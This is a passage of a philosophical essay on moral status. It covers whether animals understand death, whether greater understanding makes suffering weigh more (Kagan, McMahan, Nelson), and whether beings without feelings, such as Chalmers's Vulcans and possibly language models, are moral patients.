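If many animals have the minimal concept of death but hardly any meet Cigman's requirement, her conclusion that death is no misfortune for animals would still apply to nearly all of them. But she could no longer say that crediting animals with any concept of death takes an imaginative leap.

Lowering the requirement so that death harms only those who have the minimal concept would give strange results. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think that an animal has to learn about death from experience, and Monsó suspects that many city dogs have seen too little death to understand it. Under the lowered requirement, death would not harm such a dog or a typical three-year-old child. A farmer could also make slaughter harmless to a calf by keeping it from ever seeing a corpse.

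It is also unclear why the minimal concept would matter for this kind of harm. A lion may know that dead gazelles don't get up again, but that knowledge doesn't seem to make its own death any worse for it. If Bradley is right that death harms a cow by depriving it of a good future, the harm doesn't depend on what the cow knows about death.

The minimal concept of death matters more clearly to how animals may suffer when others die. A pig that understood what had happened to the pig in front of it might be more frightened than one that only smelled blood. Monsó thinks that when a vet has to put down one of two dogs that live together, the owner should consider how much the other should understand of what is happening.

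Monsó's 2019 conclusion about killing was only that ethicists should stop assuming that no animal can understand death, or even its own mortality. She did not argue that killing animals is wrong. In later interviews she has said that people use abilities supposedly unique to humans to justify exploiting nature, and that she hopes to encourage respect for animals. Thomason and Allen go a little further and say that if she is right, we should reconsider practices that kill animals.

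People still make the argument she opposes. *How Animals Understand Death* (Nautilus, 2025) describes a social media user who thought it acceptable to kill animals because they don't know what death is. Monsó gives reasons to doubt that all animals lack this knowledge. But even where animals do lack it, that doesn't justify killing them, any more than a three-year-old's ignorance of death would justify killing the child.

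## From 2019: whether greater understanding gives suffering more weight

A pig that understands another pig's death may suffer more than one that does not. A separate claim is that the *same* amount of suffering matters more in a being that understands more. Someone who believes in equal consideration of interests can accept the first claim, since worse suffering gives a being a stronger interest in relief, but must reject the second. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan defended the second claim in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), and McMahan hesitantly accepted a version of it two years later.

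### What understanding adds and removes

Understanding can make a bad experience much worse, in ways that infants are mostly spared. Nelson (2025), in *Suffering and Intellectual (Dis)Ability*, points out that adults dread what is coming, feel ashamed of things they did long ago, and may recognise a new pain as a sign that their cancer has returned. A woman whose relative beats her may also feel betrayed, come to loathe herself, and find it hard to trust anyone for years.

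Understanding can also make an experience easier to bear. Nelson compares an infant and an adult who feel equal pain from open-heart surgery. The adult knows that the operation will improve his health and that the pain will fade, but the infant knows neither. A dog at the vet is in much the same position. Woolfe (2018), in *Animals May Experience Pain More Intensely Than Humans*, quotes the philosopher Sahar Akhtar, who argues that people can often ease moderate pain through what they expect, and that pain may therefore sometimes be worse for animals than for us. Rakover (2019), in *Animals Suffer Too*, disputes this, arguing that human intelligence sometimes increases suffering and sometimes reduces it.

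Akhtar and Rakover could each be right about different pains. A dog that can't think about next week lacks the comfort of knowing that a pain will end, but it doesn't fear that it won't. An injection is therefore probably worse for the dog, while the first symptom of a fatal illness is probably worse for a person. Understanding may make little difference to the most severe pains. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, recalls that his kidney stones often hurt so much that he could not think at all, and he sees no reason why a dog or a chimpanzee could not have almost the same experience.

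McMahan adds that pain can harm a person more than it harms an animal, even if it feels no worse. It keeps people from work, friendship and other things that would have enriched their lives, and it can damage the years that follow, as sexual abuse in childhood often does. He expects both effects to be smaller for most animals. These are good reasons to treat a person's pain first in many real cases, but they do not show that the pain itself counts for more.

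### Suffering and intellectual disability

Nelson uses these examples to ask how intellectual ability affects a person's capacity to suffer. He leaves aside whether people with intellectual disabilities suffer more or less than others. The philosopher Licia Carlson had noticed that some people assume such a disability condemns a person to suffer, while others assume the most severely disabled people cannot suffer at all.

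Nelson rejects both assumptions and defines suffering as a bad experience that one cannot make sense of in a way that makes it worthwhile, or at least less bad. Cassell had held that suffering requires perceiving a threat to oneself as a person, which seemed to exclude infants. On Nelson's definition, infants suffer whenever they are in pain, because they cannot make sense of anything that happens to them.

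However, the definition doesn't distinguish between two effects of understanding. When the heart patient learns that his pain will fade, he may stop being afraid and so suffer less. But if he decides that the pain is worth it, he may be in just as much distress as before, and he would still want morphine.

Whichever definition is used, Nelson concludes that intellectual ability can make a person more or less prone to suffering, so nobody can tell from a diagnosis alone how prone someone is. Nelson thinks the people most at risk may be those in between, who understand enough to have many ambitions and fears but have trouble making sense of bad experiences or avoiding them. Carlson reports that many people with mild intellectual disabilities say that exclusion and being unable to lead a normal life contribute to their suffering. Nelson also cites evidence that depression is more common in the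 early stages of diseases such as dementia than in the later ones, but admits that other explanations are possible, such as patients adjusting what they want.

Nelson's mother said she was grateful that his brother, who has an intellectual disability and autism, was "not higher functioning". Nelson was puzzled at first but came to think that his brother's wishes were easy to satisfy with the support he had, and that greater abilities might have brought ambitions he could not fulfil. This is one family's experience, and it reflects good support as much as the brother's abilities.

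### Whether humans evolved to feel more pain

Humans might also feel more pain than other animals for reasons unrelated to understanding. In *The pain of altruism*, Finlay and Syal (2014) suggest that many things hurt us that do not hurt our close primate relatives, because human ancestors who asked for help survived more often than those who were "thick-skinned or stoic". Their main example is childbirth. In their view, labour pains warn of possible injury and death rather than result from injury, and a woman who sought help was more likely to survive.

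In a 2019 passage that Bensinger quotes in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Finlay extends the idea to injury and illness. She thinks pain and recovery last longer in humans because we can expect others to feed and protect us in the meantime. She adds that something similar may have happened to pets and farm animals. She also says she is not denying that animals feel pain.

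The evidence from childbirth is inconclusive. The review *How Do Women and Domestic Animals Share Parturition Pain?* reports signs of severe pain in goats and pigs giving birth, but finds that existing studies do not allow a firm comparison with women. *Evolutionary mismatch in emotional support during childbirth* describes four bonobo births at which other females stayed close and behaved supportively. If this is common, help at birth may be older than our species, and bonobos might have evolved to feel more pain for the same reason.

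The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Woolfe also quotes, has suggested almost the opposite. Pain teaches an animal not to repeat a mistake, so an animal that learns slowly might need more intense pain. But a slow learner could need more repetitions, or be born with a fear of common dangers. Finlay's hypothesis is open to a similar objection, because a woman could cry out more loudly without feeling more pain. Bensinger suggests that language makes such exaggeration easier to detect in humans, which would favour people whose pain was real. Both hypotheses are plausible, but nobody can yet measure how much pain another species feels.

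### Kagan's degrees of moral status

Even if humans do feel more pain, it would not follow that equal pains matter unequally. Kagan uses the name *unitarianism* for the view that like interests count equally, whoever has them. He defends *hierarchy*, on which all beings that count morally deserve consideration, but some count more than others. In his overview of the book, Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues as follows:

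1. The features that make a being count morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something prevents it, a being that has more of these features counts for more.
3. People have more of them than animals do, and some animals have more than others.
4. So people count for more than animals do, and some animals count for more than others.

In a review of the book, Sebo (2019) lists the capacities for well-being and for agency among the features Kagan has in mind, but does not list understanding pain separately. On Kagan's view, a woman's toothache counts for more than a mouse's because of her mental capacities in general, whether or not she understands what causes the pain.

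The second step is the doubtful one. Citizens must reach a certain age to vote, but older voters don't get extra votes. Similarly, the capacity to suffer might qualify a being for equal consideration without giving extra weight to those with more complex minds. Kagan allows exceptions to the second step and uses one to avoid ranking ordinary adults by intelligence. He argues that moral rules must suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, who could not reliably apply dozens of levels of moral status. He therefore expects about half a dozen levels at most, with all ordinary adults on the same one. As an illustration, he places dogs and pigs above cows and rabbits, and those above fish and insects.

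Kagan also argues from fairness, as Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) explain in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worse off. Most animals have far less good in their lives than people do, so if their good counts equally, we should apparently devote nearly all our effort to helping them. Kagan finds this much too demanding. Brouwer and van der Deijl think unitarians can resist the argument. Even if it succeeds, it is about how to share benefits, so Kagan needs a further argument to show that the same pain is less bad in a mouse.

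None of this is meant to defend current animal farming. Kagan calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says they count for far more than people ordinarily recognise.

### Toothaches and stubbed toes

Kagan also argues from judgments about cases. If a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, he thinks it is more important to relieve the person's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees but explains this differently: a toothache keeps a person from seeing friends, learning and working, so the person has more to lose even though the pains are equal.

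Lloyd therefore proposes a case without these losses. A person stubs a toe while walking along doing nothing in particular, and so does a dog. Neither expects the pain, it soon passes, and both immediately forget it. Lloyd thinks the person's pain matters no more than the dog's. Kagan told Lloyd that he agreed at first. He later leaned towards giving the person's pain more weight, but was less sure of this than he was about the toothache. Lloyd admits that a being's status might matter only for severe harms, which would explain why it seems irrelevant here. But if Kagan's judgment weakens once the person has nothing extra to lose, the toothache case gives his view little support.

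Sebo distrusts such judgments in general. People tend to underestimate what animals can feel and do, they favour their own species, and they know how much they would have to change if animals counted equally. These are good reasons to discount the judgment about the mouse, though they don't prove that equal consideration is right.

Delon raises a related objection. A being with a greater capacity for well-being usually has more at stake already, so if we multiply its stake by a status based on the same capacity, we count that capacity twice. Kagan can answer that how much a being has at stake differs from how much that stake matters. That is true, but he still has to show that a greater capacity makes an equal stake matter more.

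### McMahan's unconnected individuals

McMahan has a better case for hierarchy, because it avoids comparing familiar animals with people. He imagines *unconnected individuals*, which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, and never will. He does not claim that any exist. He argues roughly as follows:

1. If one unconnected individual ceased to exist and another exactly like it took over its pleasant experiences, nothing would be lost. So an unconnected individual does not matter in itself.
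2. Its pain is still bad, and that gives us a reason to stop it.
3. A person's pain gives us the same kind of reason, but a person also matters in herself, which gives us a further reason not to let her suffer.
4. So we have more reason to prevent a person's suffering than to prevent equal suffering in an unconnected individual.

McMahan suggests that the further reason might work as a multiplier. Suppose an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help her, that strength is 180 rather than 90, and we should help her first. He sets the multiplier at 1 for unconnected individuals so that nobody's suffering is discounted. Kagan's illustration sets it at 1 for persons and at fractions for animals, but he regards the choice as arbitrary, and the two methods can produce the same rankings.

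The first step shows at most that an unconnected individual's survival doesn't matter. It doesn't follow that the individual's pain matters less while it lasts. It is also hard to be sure that the two sufferings are equal. McMahan stipulates that the unconnected individual's pain is unpleasant to it, yet it has no desires, so it cannot want the pain to stop. On Carruthers's 1999 account, pain is bad because it is unwanted, so nothing bad would be happening to this individual. Someone who judges that the person's suffering matters more may be responding to this difference.

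Cows and dogs have memories and desires, so McMahan needs another argument to extend his conclusion to them. He also finds the opposite view appealing. He imagines that he and an animal are both in agony, as he was when he had kidney stones, and that a stranger who can help only one of them tosses a coin and the animal wins. McMahan thinks he could complain that people should favour other people, or that his pain was doing him more harm, but not that his higher moral status entitled him to the help.

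He nevertheless leans towards hierarchy because he thinks status affects how wrong it is to kill. Death is bad mainly because it prevents good things, whereas suffering is bad in itself. He finds it strange that higher status should strengthen the reason not to deprive a being of good things but not the reason to spare it suffering. He concludes that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, though he finds it hard to believe that it matters much less.

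The inference from killing to suffering is weak, as McMahan's own remarks suggest. Most people think it is as wrong to murder someone aged 50 as someone aged 30, although the younger victim loses far more. But they think it is much worse to torture someone for twenty hours than for ten seconds. The wrongness of causing pain seems to depend on the size of the harm in a way that the wrongness of killing does not, so moral status might affect only killing. The coin toss is better evidence about suffering, and it supports giving suffering equal weight.

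### A worked example

Suppose a woman and a dog have similar cuts that need stitches, and there is enough local anaesthetic for only one. The woman knows the stitching will take ten minutes and help her heal. The dog is terrified. The numbers below are invented, and neither patient's pain has any later effects.

| Patient | Pain from the stitches | Added by fear | Total suffering | Status multiplier | Weighted suffering |
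|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Dog | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

If understanding affects only how much a being suffers, the dog should get the anaesthetic, because without it the dog would suffer 60 units and the woman only 40. If the woman's suffering also counts for more than 1.5 times as much as the dog's, she should get it instead. Counting it double, for example, raises her total to 80. McMahan thinks the difference in weight is small, so he might multiply her suffering by only 1.2. Her total would then be 48, and the dog should still get the anaesthetic.

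Understanding could also raise the woman's total without any multiplier. If she were sure that she would lose her hand to infection, her fear might add 50 units. Her total would then be 90, and she would get the anaesthetic under both methods.

### Severe cognitive disability

Hierarchy is most troubling in comparisons between humans. Suppose a man with a profound cognitive disability and his doctor are in equal pain. If status depends on their present mental capacities, the disabled man's pain counts for less than the doctor's. McMahan's view seems to imply the same about a newborn's pain, since he doubts that the potential to become a person raises anyone's status.

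Kagan tries to soften this result with *modal personhood*. A modal person is not rational and self-aware enough to be a person but could have been one. Kagan holds that this gives the disabled man a higher status than an animal with similar capacities. He also thinks workable moral rules might give all but the most severely disabled people the same status as everyone else. He still accepts that some humans may count for less, and admits most people will find this hard to accept.

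McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, doubts that modal personism covers many of the people it is meant to protect. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind. In most severely disabled people, he says, the brain lost what it needed for personhood before consciousness began, so there was never a conscious individual who could have become a person. That argument relies on a disputed theory of identity, but another of his arguments does not. He imagines that inserting genes into a dog could gradually make it as intelligent as an adult human. If merely being able to become a person raises status, the dog would gain status too, and modal personhood would no longer set humans apart.

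Lloyd asks why it should matter what someone could have been. He compares a child whose parents lost a fortune just before she was born with a child whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came closer to being rich, but that does not give her a stronger claim to help. Similarly, how much a man's pain matters does not seem to depend on whether he nearly had greater abilities.

Equal consideration gives the better answer about the man and his doctor, because it counts their equal pains equally. It can still favour the doctor if her pain causes her more further harm, for example by keeping her from work she loves. Lloyd finds this much easier to accept than the claim that the man's equal interests count for less. He adds that a unitarian who is not a consequentialist could ignore differences in this further harm below a certain size, which might remove the doctor's priority.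 Neither reply gives the man's pain priority over an equal pain in a dog. People who think he should come first could appeal to their ties to him as relatives or fellow citizens, without saying that his pain is worse.

Some philosophers think nothing should persuade us to give up certain convictions about disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Eva Feder Kittay's conviction that it would be terribly wrong to subject someone who cannot consent to painful and dangerous experiments that could not benefit them. A unitarian can share this conviction by holding that nobody may use such a person this way, however much others would gain. The unitarian would then have to explain why the same protection does not extend to a dog.

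Crary warns that in many parts of Europe and the English-speaking world, people have compared cognitively disabled people to animals when calling for them to be subordinated, abused and killed. That history is a reason to distrust a judgment that a disabled person's pain counts for less, though it doesn't show which theory of moral status is true. A doctor who made such a judgment could also easily be wrong about how much the patient was suffering, since, as Nelson argues, a doctor can't tell from a diagnosis even how prone to suffering someone is.

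## From 2022: beings that have the concepts but may not suffer

Kagan and McMahan compared beings that can all suffer. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers asked about beings that understand a great deal but cannot suffer. He called them Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. If Vulcans are moral patients, then we cannot decide which beings deserve moral concern just by asking Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?"

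### Chalmers's Vulcans

Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious beings that see, think and act, but none of their experiences is pleasant or unpleasant. Mr Spock isn't a Vulcan in this sense, because he has some human emotions. Chalmers's Vulcans never eat for enjoyment or lose their tempers, but they may still spend years trying to advance science or help those around them because they judge these things to be important.

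In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers a runaway trolley that will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. He thinks you should not kill the five to save the one, and that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, because its experience is much poorer than ours, but he judges killing one to be roughly as bad as killing a human.

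Chalmers supports these judgments by imagining people whose joys and pains are all very faint. If they matter about as much as the rest of us, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make a large moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range seem to matter less than passionate ones, which Chalmers finds monstrous. Some real people come close to the part about pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

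Sentientists, who think that only sentient beings are moral patients, can reply, as they can to Kagan, that sentience is a threshold, so people with faint feelings count as much as anyone. The threshold isn't arbitrary, because below it nothing feels good or bad. But it is still odd that one barely noticeable twinge in a lifetime could determine whether someone counts morally.

Nobody can cause a Vulcan pain, so Chalmers's examples are mainly about killing. One could accept his judgments and still agree with Bentham that tormenting a horse is wrong because the horse suffers. Tooley could accept his judgments too. A Vulcan has an idea of itself as a lasting subject of experiences, so on Tooley's theory it has a right to life if it can want to go on existing. The main dispute is whether a Vulcan can want anything in the sense that matters.

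### Why understanding is not enough

If Vulcans are moral patients, a being can be one without being able to suffer. But Vulcans are also conscious, so their case doesn't show that having concepts is enough. Chalmers separates having concepts from being conscious with philosophical *zombies*, imagined beings that behave as we do but have no experiences. A zombie could tell the living from the dead, correct its mistakes about which was which, and draw up a will. If having the concept of death consists only of such abilities, a zombie has it. Yet Chalmers would let five zombies die to save one conscious human. He therefore thinks killing a Vulcan is so wrong because Vulcans are conscious.

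He is less sure whether to save one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies, but in practice he would save the zombies. Intelligence and agency might give them some moral status without consciousness, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them over one chicken.

Andrew Lee argues in *Speciesism & Sentientism* that excluding zombies from moral concern differs from the prejudice Singer called speciesism, because some non-humans clearly have interests, whereas nothing that lacks consciousness clearly does.

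Chalmers tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status, and that conscious *thought* is necessary and sufficient for the full status that humans have. Awkwardly, this would give newborns only partial status if they have experiences but no conscious thoughts, while a Vulcan mathematician would have full status. Chalmers calls the claim about full status "far from clear" and says he might need to add conditions if animals turn out to have conscious thoughts. Adding conditions, however, would make it even harder for newborns to qualify.

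### What a Vulcan has at stake

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that only beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure are moral patients. He suspects that when we imagine Vulcans, which can feel neither, we mistakenly give them some feelings, because it is easy to imagine removing bodily pains and leaving everything else in place. He describes an injured motorcyclist who has had so much anaesthetic that he feels no sensations but is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased to have survived, look forward to a discovery or feel disappointed when an experiment failed.

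Smithies also doubts that trolley cases show which beings have moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten your commute, even though a rainforest is not a moral patient and matters because of what it does for others. Chalmers replies that even if we stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else, killing it would still be about as bad as killing a human. This answers the rainforest comparison but not the worry that we unknowingly imagine the Vulcan with feelings, since stipulating that nobody else is affected doesn't make that mistake easier to avoid.

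Smithies removes the human resemblance by describing the Blob, a creature that drifts on the ocean floor. It sees things and can think "That is red", but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Nothing seems to make its life go better or worse. Bringing it more red objects would not benefit it, and Smithies thinks destroying it would not harm it.

Chalmers thinks any creature that can consciously think is a moral patient, though he is unsure whether a blob that only senses light is one. He includes *pure thinkers*, which reason about mathematics or philosophy but have no senses, feelings or motive to act, and judges that killing one would be comparable to killing a human.

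The Blob is the more persuasive case, because it is hard to say what a pure thinker would lose by ceasing to think if it did not care whether it continued. But a Vulcan scientist has aims, which the Blob lacks, so the Blob case shows at most that consciousness is not sufficient for being a moral patient, not that sentience is necessary.

Smithies's main argument is therefore about aims:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
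2. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleased about what it wants.
3. Vulcans cannot feel pleased about anything.
4. So nothing can go well or badly for a Vulcan, and it is not a moral patient.

Smithies supports the second step with an example from the American philosopher Warren Quinn. A man tends to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from it. The tendency explains his behaviour but seems to give him no reason to turn the radios on. Smithies thinks the same is true of a Vulcan's devotion to science, however complicated we make it.

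Chalmers replies that the Vulcan, unlike the man with the radios, pursues science because it believes science is important. Smithies thinks such a belief can only pass on reasons that come from somewhere else. Chalmers answers that one could say the same of beliefs about mathematics, which we can justify without appealing to feelings.

Chalmers seems to be right that someone can have a reason to act without feeling anything about it. A tired nurse who feels nothing about her last patient of the night still has a reason to give him his medicine, but that reason comes from the patient's good, not hers. Similarly, a Vulcan astronomer who discovers a comet may have done something worthwhile without making its own life any better. Chalmers thinks things can be meaningful, and so valuable, to any conscious being, but he calls this explanation speculative.

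The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a response to an earlier talk by Chalmers, takes a position between the two. A Vulcan's life may contain nothing good or bad, but that lack may be bad for the Vulcan, compared with the life it could have. We would then have strong moral reasons to give it feelings if we could. On this view, the Vulcan matters for its own sake but has little protection against being killed, because on the deprivation account a Vulcan that will never gain feelings loses nothing good by dying.

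### Two accounts that do not rest on suffering

Chalmers and Smithies think consciousness has special moral importance. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that it probably doesn't. He uses "sentience" for phenomenal consciousness in general, so his argument covers Vulcans' experiences as well as pains. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. Our experiences don't seem physical when we attend to them, so if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about what they are.

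The first of Kammerer's two conclusions is close to Carruthers's view that there may be no fact about whether a goldfish is conscious. Suppose that human consciousness always involves both a way of sharing information across the brain and a kind of activity in the frontal cortex. If another creature had only one of these, there might be no fact about whether it was conscious. In a later paper, *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) compares this to regularly meeting two identical twins and taking them for one man called Bob. There is no fact about which twin is Bob. Kammerer thinks moral status cannot depend on a question with no answer.

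His second conclusion is that if introspection is wrong about what pain is, we can't be so sure of what we learn from it about pain's value. We seem to know that a pain is bad just by attending to it, without any moral theory. If we can't rely on introspection for this, the belief that felt pain is much worse than its unfelt counterpart would then be one moral opinion among others, and people have been confident of false moral opinions, as most ancient Greeks were about slavery.

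Kammerer suggests basing ethics on desires instead, as Carruthers did when he explained the harm of pain as a thwarted desire. We can define desires by what they do, so we don't need introspection to tell which creatures have them. Kammerer expects desires to come in many degrees, from the simplest valuing, which some researchers attribute even to bacteria, to a person's wish to go on caring about something. This view would extend moral concern to a Vulcan and, apparently, to a zombie.

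Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, objects that introspection can be reliable about some things and wrong about others: people can be right that they are in pain, even if introspection also makes pain seem non-physical. The belief that pain is bad is consistent with materialism, so Dung sees no reason to doubt it. Kammerer replies that someone who thinks the Bible is infallible should be badly shaken by a single mistake in it, whereas someone who thinks it contains some history need not be. This reply works against anyone who claims to be certain that pain is bad. But a woman with a burn does not need infallible introspection to have good reason to think her pain is bad. Kammerer also admits it is hard to say how much of our justification is lost.

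Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, bases moral status on agency, which he defines as the ability to act intentionally. An agent wants some things for their own sake, so we can satisfy or frustrate it. It doesn't have to reflect on its reasons. A professional tennis player, for example, returns a serve for good reasons without having time to consider them. Wilcox thinks animals such as rats and fish, which seem to navigate with mental maps, can act for reasons too. On his account, overriding an animal's choice can be wrong even when it leaves the animal no worse off.

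Wilcox's theory implies that Vulcans could not exist. He argues that every agent wants something for its own sake, and that satisfying such a desire produces a pleasant feeling, so every agent can feel pleasure. He also argues that any being that can feel pleasure has desires and can act on them. If he is right, agents and sentient beings are the same beings.

The weak point is the claim that getting what one wants must produce pleasure. Chalmers cites neuroscientists who distinguish a brain system for wanting from one for liking and argue that each can work without the other. If an agent could want things but never like anything, Wilcox would have to either accept that it counts morally, so that his account covers Vulcans after all, or exclude it and make moral status depend on feeling rather than agency alone. He could reply that the evidence concerns particular wants in creatures that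 also like things. In *Agential value*, Delon defends the view Wilcox avoids, that things can be good or bad for beings that are not sentient and that such beings would have moral status.

The table compares the four accounts. It assumes that the newborn can feel pain and wants it to stop.

| Basis of moral status | Newborn | Vulcan scientist | Blob that thinks | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and displeasure (Smithies) | yes | no | no | no |
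| Consciousness (Chalmers) | yes, perhaps partial | yes | yes | probably not |
| Desires (Kammerer's suggestion) | yes | yes | no | apparently yes |
| Agency (Wilcox) | yes | could not exist | no | could not exist |

### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Vulcans may understand death well enough, because they don't need feelings to grasp that a dead colleague will never do anything again. It is less clear that they can understand pain. The nearest real cases are people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have never felt it.

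*Walking a fine line*, a paper on empathy in doctors, describes how Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of people who had never felt pain while showing them others in pain. The sight activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, as it did in ordinary volunteers. Among the people who had never felt pain, those who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy had more activity in two regions towards the front of the brain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that pictures of injuries distress these patients.

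This might suggest that they know what pain feels like, but *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives two reasons for caution. The patients used additional prefrontal regions, so they may have worked out what others felt by reasoning about their minds. The insula and cingulate cortex may also respond to anything that stands out as important, not specifically to pain.

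Whether these people have the full concept of pain depends on what it includes. They can learn what causes pain, how it makes people behave, and why someone in pain needs help. They know far more about pain than someone who can only sort distributors by shape knows about distributors. But Kammerer thinks we also have a concept of pain that we usually form by introspection, and that we know pain is bad simply by applying this concept. A person who has never felt pain presumably lacks this concept, but she can still reason that pain must be bad in something like the way grief or nausea is. A Vulcan, which has no unpleasant experiences to reason from, could know everything about how people avoid pain without knowing what they are avoiding.

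Even if the full concept requires the feeling, a surgeon who had never felt pain could still know that her patient needs an anaesthetic.

### Language models as a test case

Chalmers thinks the first real Vulcans might be computers. Engineers have standard ways to build something like perception and thought into a machine, but no agreed way to build in feelings. In 2023 he listed features that the AI systems of the time lacked and might need in order to be conscious, including senses, a body and unified agency. He thinks a system with all these features might well be conscious, but finds it much less clear whether it would feel anything good or bad. If only sentient beings count, people could treat a conscious system without such feelings as a tool, but if Chalmers is right, doing so might be a moral catastrophe.

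The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* describes a similar choice about existing systems. If moral standing requires consciousness, it is doubtful that any of them has moral standing. If a simple kind of desire is enough and does not require consciousness, some of them may already have moral standing. Kammerer's suggestion about desires seems to support the second view.

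Language models use the words "pain" and "death" fluently, but whether they have the concepts depends again on the test for having a concept. Chalmers's pure thinkers have no senses, so on his view the lack of a body would not by itself prevent a model from understanding death. Fluency is weaker evidence that a model has the full concept of pain. If that concept comes from feeling pain, a model that feels nothing lacks it.

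Inferring feelings from what a model writes is harder still. Kirgis, in *Is consciousness prerequisite for moral patienthood?*, starts from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984), which imagines a series of machines, from ones that merely react to their surroundings to ones that seem to have thought, foresight and egotism. Kirgis concludes that very simple designs can lead people to see purpose and selfhood in a machine. His examples from 2025 are a robot that keeps its footing when someone kicks it, and Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which described itself as an inverted philosophical zombie.

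Neither example is good evidence of feeling. The robot needs only a way to keep its balance. The model learned from the writing of people who have feelings and argue about zombies, so it might produce such a remark whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, a model's denial that it feels pain would be poor evidence that it doesn't. A calf that limps and guards an injured leg has never read a description of pain, so learning from human writing can't explain its behaviour.
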